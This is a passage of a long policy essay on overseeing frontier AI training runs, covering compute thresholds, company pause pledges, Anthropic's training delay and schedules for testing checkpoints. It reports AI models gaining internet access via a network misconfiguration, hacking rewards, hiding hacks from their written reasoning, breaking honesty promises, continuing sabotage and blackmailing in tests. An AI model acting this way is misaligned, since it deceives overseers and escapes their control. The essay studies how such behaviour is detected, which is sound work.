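where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. Backpropagation then takes about four more operations per weight. In an invented plan with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

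An inspector can check the figure without reading the company's code, because chips, electricity and cloud contracts leave records outside the company. A forecast of hacking ability, by contrast, comes from the company's own researchers. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that rate, it completes 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, and ten thousand of them would need about 52 days for this run. If the company has reserved the same chips for a year, the inspector has good reason to ask how it plans to use them for the other ten months.

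However, the amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Suppose developers' methods become three times as efficient every year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ no longer covers it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but it then applies to smaller companies and to many harmless models.

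This is already a practical problem. Based on the figure Anthropic's McCandlish disclosed, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, if McCandlish counted the same things as the law. The European threshold is ten times lower and may still cover them.

Two runs of the same size can also produce very different models, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models. Fine-tuning is another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, but adding a dangerous skill may take far less.

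A threshold on the number of training operations is a reasonable way to choose which plans to review, as long as regulators can revise it and add special cases, as the US order did for biology. Neither this threshold nor a limit on pretraining loss should decide the outcome of the review.

### What companies have promised

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited three earlier pledges from AI companies when it presented the bill. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely and safeguards were missing. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its guardrails, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The office complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to act on these pledges.

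The pledges differ in how much they require before training. According to the office, Meta and OpenAI promised to stop once their technology had become too dangerous. They could keep that promise without reviewing a plan, by training a model, discovering the dangerous ability and then stopping, but the weights would already exist. Anthropic's pledge, the only one of the three no longer in force, came closest to a review of a planned run. It covered the decision to scale up, which a company can make only by comparing the next model's expected abilities with the safeguards it will have.

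According to Lorica, OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, after an internal model exploited a mistake in the network's configuration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since said that it protects its training systems by cutting off live internet access, putting several layers of isolation around the model, and using its strongest models to test these defences.

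Lorica is cautious about new regulation but considers training security the least controversial of the current proposals, because much of it is basic good practice. A regulator could require measures like these before any large run starts, since an inspector can test them in advance. Such an inspection might have caught the mistake behind the September incident.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay mainly about legislation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at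 the time, and it wanted to use the delay primarily to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

This is a clear example of a company choosing to delay at the first of the four moments for review. In its stated reasons, Anthropic compared the safeguards it had with the ones it wanted and did not forecast that the model would cross a particular threshold. A company can make that comparison with some confidence before training, at least for security, because engineers can attack the store that will hold the weights in December to see whether it is secure. The comparison is harder for alignment, because the model does not exist yet and engineers can test only earlier models and the methods they plan to use.

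Amodei called the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The company will therefore judge its own work against its own standard. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the shares rose 15.9% that day.

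Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a pretence. Evaluators with employee-like access could check more directly by comparing the schedules from before and after the decision and looking at how Anthropic used the reserved chips in December.

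Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with smaller models and experiments, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

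The estimate comes from a model and depends on uncertain assumptions about how research speeds up. But even if it is too low by a factor of five, the postponement is only about two weeks, which does very little to slow AI down.

The delay is more useful as time to prepare. If engineers use the six weeks to finish protecting the weights, the first valuable checkpoint will be better defended, whether or not dangerous abilities arrive three days later. The small estimate is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a company can gain six weeks of preparation while losing only a few days of progress. The benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the time, so outsiders would learn more from the results of a simulated theft in January than from the length of the delay.

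### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei wants a law to make such decisions compulsory for every leading company. The essay proposes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period after training to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a mechanism for pacing the whole field. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began training a model or using one internally. The government could block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined administrative process intended to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

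Amodei suggests pacing AI development by blocking "models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", ABC News reports. The rule covers both training and deployment. It is straightforward to apply to deployment, because officials can test the finished model. A planned training run has not yet produced a model to test, so officials would have to block it based on a forecast or the previous model's abilities. Alternatively, they could let the run start and stop it if a checkpoint crosses a threshold. A law would have to specify which of these counts as sufficient evidence, because otherwise a company could challenge every refusal as speculation.

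Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI can be built safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under his proposal, complying with the law would not protect companies from lawsuits. This matters when reviewing a planned training run, because a company that could answer any later claim by pointing to an approved plan would have less reason to look for dangers the reviewers had missed.

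### Critics who want more and critics who want less

Lifland supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block a run, but disagrees about what this would achieve. Given the current state of risk assessment, Lifland expects contested judgement calls whenever officials decide whether safeguards match a model's abilities. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating.

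Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer an alternative that avoids judging individual runs. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power among customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. A cap would limit the share for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by a year. They think even this cap is most likely insufficient and should be used to gain time for a more durable policy.

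This proposal keeps the main advantage of a compute threshold, since an auditor can count chip-hours. It also covers experiments and reinforcement learning, which a rule about single pretraining runs can miss. But a cap would apply equally to a plan that protects the model's weights well and one that doesn't protect them at all, so it could not replace a review of safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, makes a different complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but considers even Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate. If he is right, a law that extended Anthropic's practices to other companies would allow training runs that it should block.

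David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects from the other side. He calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would create rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the costs are fixed. A large laboratory can spread them over a single family of models, but they make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

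The argument about costs is sound. To use invented figures, a $5 million assessment adds 1% to the cost of a $500 million run and doubles the cost of a $5 million one. But a threshold based on computing operations or revenue would remove most of the problem by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for its framework requirement. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Legislators have to choose between covering those models and sparing their developers the cost. A review of planned runs seems worth its cost mainly for the largest ones.

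Sacks's charge about motives is harder to test. Anthropic would gain if a law burdened its smaller rivals. But it has also accepted a delay that its rivals have not matched, and it opposes the protection from lawsuits that a company seeking favourable rules might want. Its motive does not determine whether the rules are good. As of early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new law. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves.

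### When a forecast should change the decision

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how good a forecast must be to be useful to a reviewer. Suppose that the safeguards for a planned run are not ready and that a delay would be long enough to finish them. Delaying causes a loss of 5 units whether or not the model would cross the capability threshold. Starting at once causes no loss if the model stays below the threshold, but a loss of 100 units if the model crosses it while the company is unprepared.

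If p is the chance of crossing, starting at once has an expected cost of 100p. The reviewer should delay when

100p > 5, that is, when p > 5%

Suppose 10% of runs like this one cross the threshold. With no other information, the reviewer should delay, because delaying has a loss of 5 and going ahead has an expected loss of 10.

Now the developer adds a forecast that flags runs as likely to cross. It flags 80% of the runs that will cross and wrongly flags 30% of those that won't. Out of 1,000 such runs, 100 will cross. The forecast flags 80 of these and 270 of the other 900, so 23% of the 350 flagged runs cross. Of the 650 unflagged runs, 20 cross, which is 3%. The reviewer should delay the flagged runs and let the others start. This lowers the average cost from 5 to 3.75, of which 1.75 comes from delays and 2 from crossings that the forecast missed.

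A weaker forecast flags only 50% of the crossings, with the same 30% false alarm rate. An unflagged run then has a 7% chance of crossing, which is still above 5%, so the reviewer should delay the run whatever the forecast shows. Letting unflagged runs start would raise the average loss to 6.6, which is worse than delaying every run.

| Forecast | Chance of crossing after a flag | Chance of crossing without a flag | Best decision |
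|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | Delay |
| Flags 80% of crossings | 23% | 3% | Delay only after a flag |
| Flags 50% of crossings | 16% | 7% | Delay either way |

The result depends heavily on how much harm would come from delay and from being unprepared. If being unprepared does 1,000 units of harm, the reviewer should delay at any chance above 0.5%, and even the better forecast makes no difference, because 3% is still above that cut-off. If it does only 20 units, the cut-off rises to 25% and the reviewer should never delay, even after a flag. This accounts for part of the dispute over Amodei's proposal. People who fear the loss of human control consider being unprepared so harmful that no available forecast could reassure them, while those who mainly fear losing a race to China consider delay so harmful that no available forecast would persuade them to wait. Better forecasts would help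 only people whose estimates of these harms fall in between.

Nobody knows the rates of missed crossings and false alarms for real forecasts of dangerous abilities. The forecast for the Cybench hacking tests was too low, which is the kind of error that causes missed crossings, but one case is too few to estimate a rate. Companies could start measuring these rates by registering a forecast for each threshold before every large run and publishing it with the test results, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's programming scores. Since each company makes only a few large runs a year, they would need to pool their records.

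A reviewer can also approve the run on the condition that it stops for tests at set points. Suppose these stops cost 2 units and catch most crossings in time, reducing the average cost of a crossing from 100 to 20. The expected cost is then 2 + 20p, which is lower than that of an unconditional start when p is above 2.5% and lower than that of a delay when p is below 15%. At the original 10%, with no forecast, the expected cost is 4, compared with 5 for a delay. The calculation assumes that the tests find the ability while the model is still in training and that the company stops the run when they do.

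## Testing a model while it is being trained

If a company approves a training run on the condition that it stops for tests, someone has to decide when to stop it and what to test. Pretraining has no natural pauses. A half-trained model does badly on most tests even when it has learned a lot, so testers have to prepare a checkpoint before its scores mean much.

### What sets off a test

Developers can schedule tests by computation, loss or calendar date. If they use computation, they compare the run with the last model they tested fully. For example, a developer might test each time effective compute quadruples. If the last fully tested model took 1 unit, the tests come when the new run reaches 4, 16 and 64 units. More efficient training methods make the tests come sooner. If the methods are three times as efficient, the run reaches 4 units of effective compute after 1.33 units of actual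 computation. The developer has to estimate that factor of three from small runs, and if the estimate is too low, the test comes late.

Scheduling tests by training loss avoids the estimate, because better methods lower the loss directly. The developer might schedule a test each time the loss falls by 0.05, and the training software can start it automatically. A loss well below the forecast curve also justifies an unscheduled test, because the reviewer approved the run based on that forecast. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss on ordinary text, so a loss rule is of little use at that stage.

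Calendar rules cover improvements that the other two rules miss, such as a better harness. But progress per month varies. Claude Mythos Preview made an estimated six to nine months of ordinary progress in two months, and testing every six months could have missed that entire jump. Developers can also tie tests to events, such as adding new reinforcement-learning tasks or the first use of a model by their own staff. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was tied to first use by staff.

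### How far apart the tests fall

Suppose a run lasts a hundred days at a steady rate and ends at 100 times the effective compute of the previous model. A fourfold rule puts tests on days 4, 16 and 64, which leaves 36 days, and 36% of the computation, after the last test. The share would be larger if the run ended just short of the next test, at 256 units. Almost 192 of those units would come after the test at 64, or nearly 75%. For a rule with factor k, the share of computation after the last test can approach

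1 − 1/k

Spacing the tests more closely reduces this share but takes more computation. The last column of the table is based on an illustrative assumption that preparing a checkpoint takes 5% of the computation spent up to that point.

| Spacing | Tests in a run ending at 100 | Computation after the last test | Worst case for any run | Extra computation for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 20 | 13% | 20% | 21% |
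| Twofold | 6 | 36% | 50% | 6% |
| Fourfold | 3 | 36% | 75% | 4% |
| Sixfold | 2 | 64% | 83% | 2% |

Under a fourfold rule, a successor with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last tested model would need no test during training. This case is more realistic than a hundredfold jump, and it is close to the worst case.

Developers can do better by scheduling tests backward from the planned end of the run. Tests at 50%, 75% and 90% of the computation leave only 10% after the last test, and preparation then takes about 11% extra computation. If a developer extends the run, it has to add tests.

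Wide spacing between tests is safer if the alarm is set low enough. On the invented curves used earlier to illustrate forecasting, a model with a final score of 50% would have scored 32% at a quarter of the computation and 27% at a sixth. If the capability threshold is 50%, the alarm must therefore be set at about 32% for a fourfold rule and about 27% for a sixfold rule. This works only for abilities that improve gradually. On the four tests where Du and colleagues found a long flat stretch, a low score just before the rise would have been falsely reassuring.

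### The intervals companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks from their models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were early to specify numerical intervals between tests.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, had a stricter testing rule than the revision of October 2024. The company first promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. According to the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the revision kept the fourfold threshold but no longer counted post-training improvements towards it, and allowed those to accumulate for six months. Anthropic would "routinely" check whether either limit had been reached, and would run a comprehensive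 assessment if one had. According to the post, this is weaker than a promise to run the comprehensive assessment at least every six months. I think that is right, because the routine check has no deadline, so the comprehensive assessment isn't guaranteed to follow when a limit is reached.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from early 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* explains that experience with earlier versions had shown how uncertain it is when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Risk reports remain central to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, so a time-based schedule appears to have replaced the fourfold rule. A report can draw on tests made during training, but a two-month training run could begin and end between two reports.

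In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. These "early-warning evaluations" were meant to warn the company if a model might reach a capability threshold, which it called a critical capability level, before the next round of tests. The post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* describes the safety margin as at least sixfold in effective compute, to match the interval between tests. When a test gave a warning, the company would draw up a response plan.

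The early-warning tests still apply. Google DeepMind (2025) described them in September as the core of its risk assessment, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. It is unclear whether the company still spaces the tests by a factor of six. The *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the company to change the approach as it learns more.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these continuing checks as light-touch evaluations. The Code sets no numerical trigger for them. Companies choose their own trigger points, which can depend on computation, time or the stage of development, and justify them in their safety frameworks.

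| Policy | Computation | Time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold jump, also during training | Every three months | Replaced |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold, without post-training | Six months of post-training improvements | Replaced |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | – | Risk report every three to six months | In force |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Aim of every sixfold increase | Every three months of fine-tuning | Early-warning tests kept, interval unclear |
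| EU Code of Practice | Company's choice | Company's choice | In force for signatories |

A company may test more often than its policy requires. The required minimum matters to outsiders because a company in a hurry can drop a voluntary test without explaining why.

### Preparing a checkpoint

Testing a raw checkpoint underestimates what the finished model will be able to do, and not only because there is more training to come. One cause is the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually keep it fairly high for most of pretraining, so that the model learns quickly, and lower it towards zero near the end. Until then, the weights keep overshooting good values, and the loss stays higher than it would be if they had settled. If lowering the learning rate reduced the loss from 2.25 to 2.20, the raw checkpoint would score twelve points too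 low on the invented curve.

The checkpoint also lacks post-training, so it may not follow instructions, and it has never practised with the tools in its harness. A developer can correct for part of this in five steps:

1. Copy the checkpoint to a separate, guarded store, so that the main run can go on.
2. Train the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero.
3. Fine-tune the copy on examples of good answers and of tool use.
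4. Connect it to the previous model's harness and check on an easy task that it can use the tools.
5. Run the tests, then delete the copy or guard it as closely as a finished model.

Brief fine-tuning can help reveal abilities early in training, as Snell and colleagues found when they compared fine-tuned checkpoints with ones that had not been fine-tuned. But it cannot reproduce the effects of months of reinforcement learning, which gave recent models much of their skill. Tests of even a late checkpoint can underestimate the final model. The early version of Mythos Preview, for example, was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

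Preparing the model for testing takes computation, and the developer also has to choose whether to pause the training run during the tests. If the tests take five days and ten thousand chips cost $2 an hour each, pausing costs $2.4 million. Letting the run continue avoids this expense, but in a hundred-day run the model receives another 5% of its training before anyone has the results.

Tests of tendencies need a different kind of caution, because the fine-tuning in the third step can create the tendency that testers find. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, trace many of the safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models to fine-tuning on example answers. A "teacher" model wrote these answers, and the fine-tuned models picked up some of its traits, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived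 scenario. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not.

A tester who prepares a checkpoint with examples left over from an older model may measure the behavior of that model's teacher. The examples planned for the finished model would be better, if they already exist.

Tendencies can also weaken during training. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports a test in which Mythos Preview had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. An earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. If a checkpoint can write an exploit, the finished model very probably can too, but a checkpoint's bad tendencies may disappear before release and new ones may appear.

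### Which tests run first and what stops the run

Automatic tests come first because they are easy to repeat at every testing point. They include multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and short hacking tasks that a program can mark. Testers should also record the probability the model assigns to each step of a known solution, since counting successes is unreliable when they are rare.

Long agent tasks are slower and far more expensive, so evaluators run them only if results on the cheaper tests have changed. Review by human experts, such as biologists who judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory, is slower still. Full elicitation generally has to wait for the finished model.

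A suitable rule for the conditional approval described earlier would be that the developer sets the alarm below the capability threshold, by a margin that depends on the spacing of the tests.

| Result at a stop | What happens to the run |
|---|---|
| Scores within the forecast range and below the alarm | It continues to the next scheduled test |
| Scores above the forecast range but below the alarm | It continues; the developer refits the forecast and brings the next test forward |
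| A cheap test reaches the alarm | It pauses for fuller tests, unless the safeguards for the threshold already work |
| Fuller tests show that the model has crossed the threshold and safeguards are not ready | It stops, and staff cannot use the model |

The developer should write these rules down before the run starts, because by day 64 it will have spent most of the money and have a strong motive to dismiss an alarming score as a fluke. If the developer stops the run, it can resume from the same checkpoint once the safeguards are ready, so the work is not lost.

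### Looking for earlier signs inside the model

Test scores show an ability only once the model can use it. Some researchers have looked inside models for changes that might appear earlier. The best-understood cases are sudden changes in small networks.

In 2022 Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, small mechanisms that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time "Ms" appears. These mechanisms formed in a short window early in training and left a visible bump in the loss curve. In the same window, the models became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Because the two changes coincided, watching for induction heads would have helped a developer understand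 the new skill but would not have given advance warning of it.

Grokking is more promising. Power and colleagues coined the term in 2022 for a delay they saw in small networks trained on arithmetic. The networks soon memorised their training problems but kept failing on new ones for a long time before learning to solve those too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. It represented the numbers as waves and combined them using rules from trigonometry.

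Once Nanda and colleagues knew this, they could remove the wave components at each stage of training and measure how much worse the network did on the sums it had practised. This measurement began to change after about 1,400 passes through the data, but the network's performance on new sums improved sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. The measurement would therefore have given thousands of passes of warning. But they designed it by studying a network that had already learned the task, and a developer watching for a new ability in a large model has no finished example to study.

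Researchers have begun to study larger models. In 2025 Li, Fan and Zhou examined checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. They found that the tokens' routes became more orderly as the model learned to generalise, even after the training loss had levelled off, and that this change tracked the model's scores on standard tests. The method could reduce the testing needed, but it concerns general performance, and developers cannot use it to predict that a model is about to learn to write exploits.

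The most relevant evidence for a safety reviewer comes from reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings by Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, simple detectors called linear probes could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from harder ones. This internal distinction grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

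A tester who looked only at scores or written reasoning would have missed those signs. But Anthropic knew what to look for, because people had suspected for years that models might learn to think about their graders. Testers don't seem to have comparable advance warning of unfamiliar dangerous abilities, so scores from well-prepared checkpoints remain the better way to detect them.

### Separate tests for reinforcement learning

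Reinforcement learning needs its own testing schedule. As the Price equation discussed earlier shows, a rare trait can spread if it correlates with reward, and the developer's last pretraining test may not have detected it. Useful times to test include after a fixed number of updates, when a new set of tasks is added, and when reward hacking increases.

A developer that sees reward hacking become more common during training should test the checkpoint for wider misbehaviour, as well as repairing the faulty task. Anthropic found that models which learned to hack rewards on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied the effect outside Anthropic's production environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They published some of their checkpoints, so outsiders can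 examine intermediate stages of training.

Reward-seeking is harder to detect. A model that wants a high grade and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Asking the model to choose between the two in a prompt does not work well either. Højmark and colleagues show cases in which a model recognised the test and sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Their own method changes what the model believes through fine-tuning:

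1. The researchers describe an invented world in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another.
2. A language model turns each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as articles, memos and training manuals. The documents describe what people or graders prefer, and never how AI models behave, so that the model under test has no behaviour to imitate.
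3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the first style.

If R₁ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants this style, and R₂ is the rate in the other copy, the result is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

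A positive gap means the model favors the grader's side. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to checkpoints from the o3 run described earlier. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to rise during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were just more easily influenced by whatever they had read.

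In another test, with higher stakes, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

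Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The difference in log-odds grew from 0.75 to 4.2.

The late version broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. An ordinary honesty test would therefore have revealed a problem but not its cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If the developer penalised broken promises, the model might learn only that this particular grader rewards honesty, and keep breaking promises wherever it expected a different grader or none.

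These results come from a single run at one company, and the upward trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. As a side effect of the documents, both early copies broke their promises less often than the untouched early version, probably because so much material about honesty had made it more prominent. The comparison between the two copies accounts for this, but the individual percentages do not measure how often o3 would break a promise in ordinary use.

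Højmark and colleagues worked with saved checkpoints, but a developer could use the method during a run. Each copy needs about 20 million tokens of documents, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Nobody has established how large a gap would justify stopping a run, but a developer could treat a steady rise in the gap as a reason to pause, examine the graders and change the tasks.

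### When a run departs from its plan

Tests during training can also catch mistakes in carrying out the plan. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by leaving its shortcuts out of the reasoning.

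Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety document. During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

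A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model hacked 100 times in a batch of tasks at the start, and the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen hacking fall by a tenth when it had actually risen by a quarter.

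Google's researchers measured the effect after the fact, in "an existing small training run, not part of any production model". They do not say when the mistake was discovered, so their account does not show that a test caught it during the run. A suitable test would have been fairly simple. At each stop, the developer could count the hacks visible in the solutions and the hacks mentioned in the reasoning, and pause the run if the two counts diverged. The developer could also check which parts of the model's output reach each grader, since the software may penalise reasoning even if the plan rules this out.

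Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for errors similar to Google's. CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. One of the errors affected about 8% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's main worry is that such errors damage the measurements a company would need to decide when to pause.

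The companies had reason to be careful, because OpenAI had already recommended against strong training pressure on written reasoning. Such pressure does not remove all misbehaviour and can teach a model to hide its intent. Correcting the software may not be enough to prevent this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that reasoning can become less revealing even when the grader sees only the final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Because the answer follows from the reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning can also make a rewarded answer more likely, so training strengthens both. Developers therefore need to measure how informative the reasoning is throughout reinforcement learning, even when the run goes as planned.

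Some tests are developed too late to use while a model is being trained. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. A developer that has kept its checkpoints can run a new test on them, find out when the ability appeared, and schedule an earlier test in the next training run.

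## What only tests of the finished model can show

When training ends, testers can work with the model that people will use. They no longer have to estimate what the rest of the run will add, and they can give the model its real tools and let it work for days. A post-training assessment therefore provides better evidence about dangerous abilities than any earlier review. But by then the weights already exist, and a model can pass the assessment and still be dangerous.

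### From a threat model to a decision on release

A post-training assessment begins with a threat model, as the review of the password-reset service did. Suppose the developer worries that criminals will use the model to break into company networks. The assessment might go like this:

1. Testers turn the threat into tasks. An attacker has to find a way in, collect passwords, move from one computer to the next and reach the valuable data. The testers build a task for each of these and another for the whole attack, because a model may manage every part and still fail to join them up.
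2. They elicit the model's best performance. They switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, connect it to the tools an attacker would have, let it write at length and run many attempts. They also read the failures, since a broken tool can make a capable model look weak.
3. They compare the results with the capability threshold.
4. Executives decide whether staff may use the model, for what work and under what monitoring.
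5. Executives decide on release. For this they need more tests with the safeguards switched on, because customers will get the model and its safeguards together.

Comparing a model with the threshold takes judgement. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Testers can't attack real power stations, so they attack practice networks and judge how far the results apply to real systems. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level. When tests can't rule out that level, a cautious developer would prepare as if the model had reached it.

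Assessing tendencies takes a different calculation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether Mythos Preview might sabotage the organisations that use it, for example by hiding a flaw in their code or corrupting the training data of later models. The model would have to attempt this and succeed, so

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Anthropic estimates the chance that a model will attempt sabotage from behavioural tests, records of training and experience with earlier models. It estimates the chance that an attempt would succeed from the model's ability to act covertly and the strength of the company's monitoring and security. As a hypothetical example, if a new model were half as likely as the last one to attempt sabotage but three times as likely to succeed when it tried, it would be 1.5 times as risky. Anthropic could therefore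 call Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and still rate the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### Tools and long tasks

Reinforcement learning during post-training teaches a model to use tools and to keep working towards a goal, so testers can't measure either skill properly until post-training is over. Performance on long tasks is especially hard to predict from short ones. Mistakes accumulate over hours of work, but a model that notices its mistakes can recover, and testers can't tell from short tasks which effect is stronger.

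The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for both kinds of skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

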